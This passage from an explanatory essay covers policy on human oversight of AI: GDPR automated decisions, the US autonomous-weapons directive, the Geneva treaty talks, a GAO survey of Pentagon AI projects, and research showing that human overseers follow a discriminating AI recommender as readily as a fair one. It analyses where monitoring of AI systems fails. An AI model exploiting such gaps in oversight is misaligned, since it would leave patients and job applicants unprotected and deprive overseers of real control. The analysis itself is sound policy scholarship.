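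An earlier ruling partly closes this loophole. In 2023 the Court held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation might count as the decision if physicians nearly always follow it. That case was about contracts, though, and a court might not extend its reasoning to decisions about hospital beds.

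If the older man dies, the GDPR no longer protects his data, although member states may make their own rules. His family, who have the strongest reason to ask, may have to rely on medical law or a lawsuit.

### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes. The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

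Article 36 demands meaningful human control over each individual attack. Under the directive, human judgment can come earlier and be more general. A commander may decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

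This flexibility has some merit. A gun that defends a ship against missiles can't wait for a person to approve each shot, and Wood's commander, who limits a weapon to warships in an empty stretch of sea, seems to have made the important choices beforehand. But a standard this flexible may exclude nothing, as Article 36 objected about Britain's promise of human control. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense.

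The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Operators must be trained in what the weapon can and can't do, and its controls must be "readily understandable" to them. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions. These rules help with tracing because they require people to understand the weapon and approve it. They do much less to ensure that anyone learns why it selected a particular target.

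A former official whose office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that both sides have misread it, with campaigners seeming to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots and many people inside the department thinking the policy banned autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) read the new version correctly and still called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical and legal problems. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) examines the text in detail. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, and he and Horowitz wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control discussed earlier.

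The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September with no publicly known update, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

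Other documents suggest which way policy is moving. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The text is unpublished, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg account of it. The doctrine predicts a shift from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the shift happens, operators will monitor actions that AI starts, and the research on displays indicated that seeing more of a machine's workings helps least in that job.

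The vagueness also affects the companies that supply the software. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Because the directive doesn't ban any kind of weapon, a promise to stay within the law gives Anthropic much less than the clause it wanted.

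### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could set a stricter standard for everyone. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

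The states did agree that a group of government experts should develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the agreement a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

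Most governments say they want a different result. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about a hundred countries at the conference supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and under the consensus rule a single objection would have blocked it. Drafts from the talks have combined the two vocabularies by asking for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. If the final text keeps that wording and isn't binding, it may add little to what the American directive already requires.

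In 2021 the Pentagon asked its AI projects to follow six principles, which include monitoring systems in real time, but some projects may not be following them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four officials answered that their project's requirements did not match the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, and an operator can hardly exercise judgment over a system that nobody monitors. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office in charge of teaching the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

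### Do overseers catch what the law expects them to catch?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that give people a role in checking government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, others preserve an official's discretion to overrule the machine, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. Second, the promise of human checking makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or contested algorithms, while blame for the results can fall on frontline officials.

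*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has since tested this with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a program that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair program showed less gender bias, though the participants' own biases still had some influence. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the program.

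An overseer may add little protection. Suppose the biased program wrongly recommends rejecting 20 women, and overseers follow 70 per cent of all recommendations, good or bad. Fourteen of the women lose the job. The other six avoid rejection only because the overseers reject 30 per cent of recommendations, including good ones. A fair program would not have made any of the 20 wrong recommendations.

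The AI Act will require oversight in both hiring and lending, so this result raises a concern about Article 14. The lawmakers anticipated overreliance, as their reference to automation bias shows. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how the Act divides responsibility for this bias between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. The supplier must make overseers aware of the bias, but that doesn't give a physician more time to read, because the hospital decides how many patients she has to watch.

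These duties still have a reasonable defence. The Joint Research Centre tested whether people notice bias spread across recommendations that each look plausible, which is about the hardest thing to ask of an overseer. A physician who misses a slight preference for married patients may still notice that the agent has started sending everyone home, or listen when a patient tells her his record is wrong. The patient also has a person to argue with. Human oversight can be worth having even if it falls far short of "a panacea", which is how too many people see it, according to an expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

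The wording of Article 14 supports this defence, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively. Just putting a person in front of a screen doesn't satisfy that. On a strict reading, evidence like the Joint Research Centre's is an argument against particular designs. A regulator could ask the supplier of the triage agent for proof that physicians catch its mistakes, and reject the agent if they don't. We won't know whether regulators will read the article this strictly until December 2027 at the earliest.

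Green proposes that a public agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and give the public a chance to review the case before going ahead. A hospital could do much the same without waiting for the law, by checking how many of its own physicians notice a planted preference for married patients. If few do, the hospital can't rely on them to catch that kind of bias and should test the agent for it directly.
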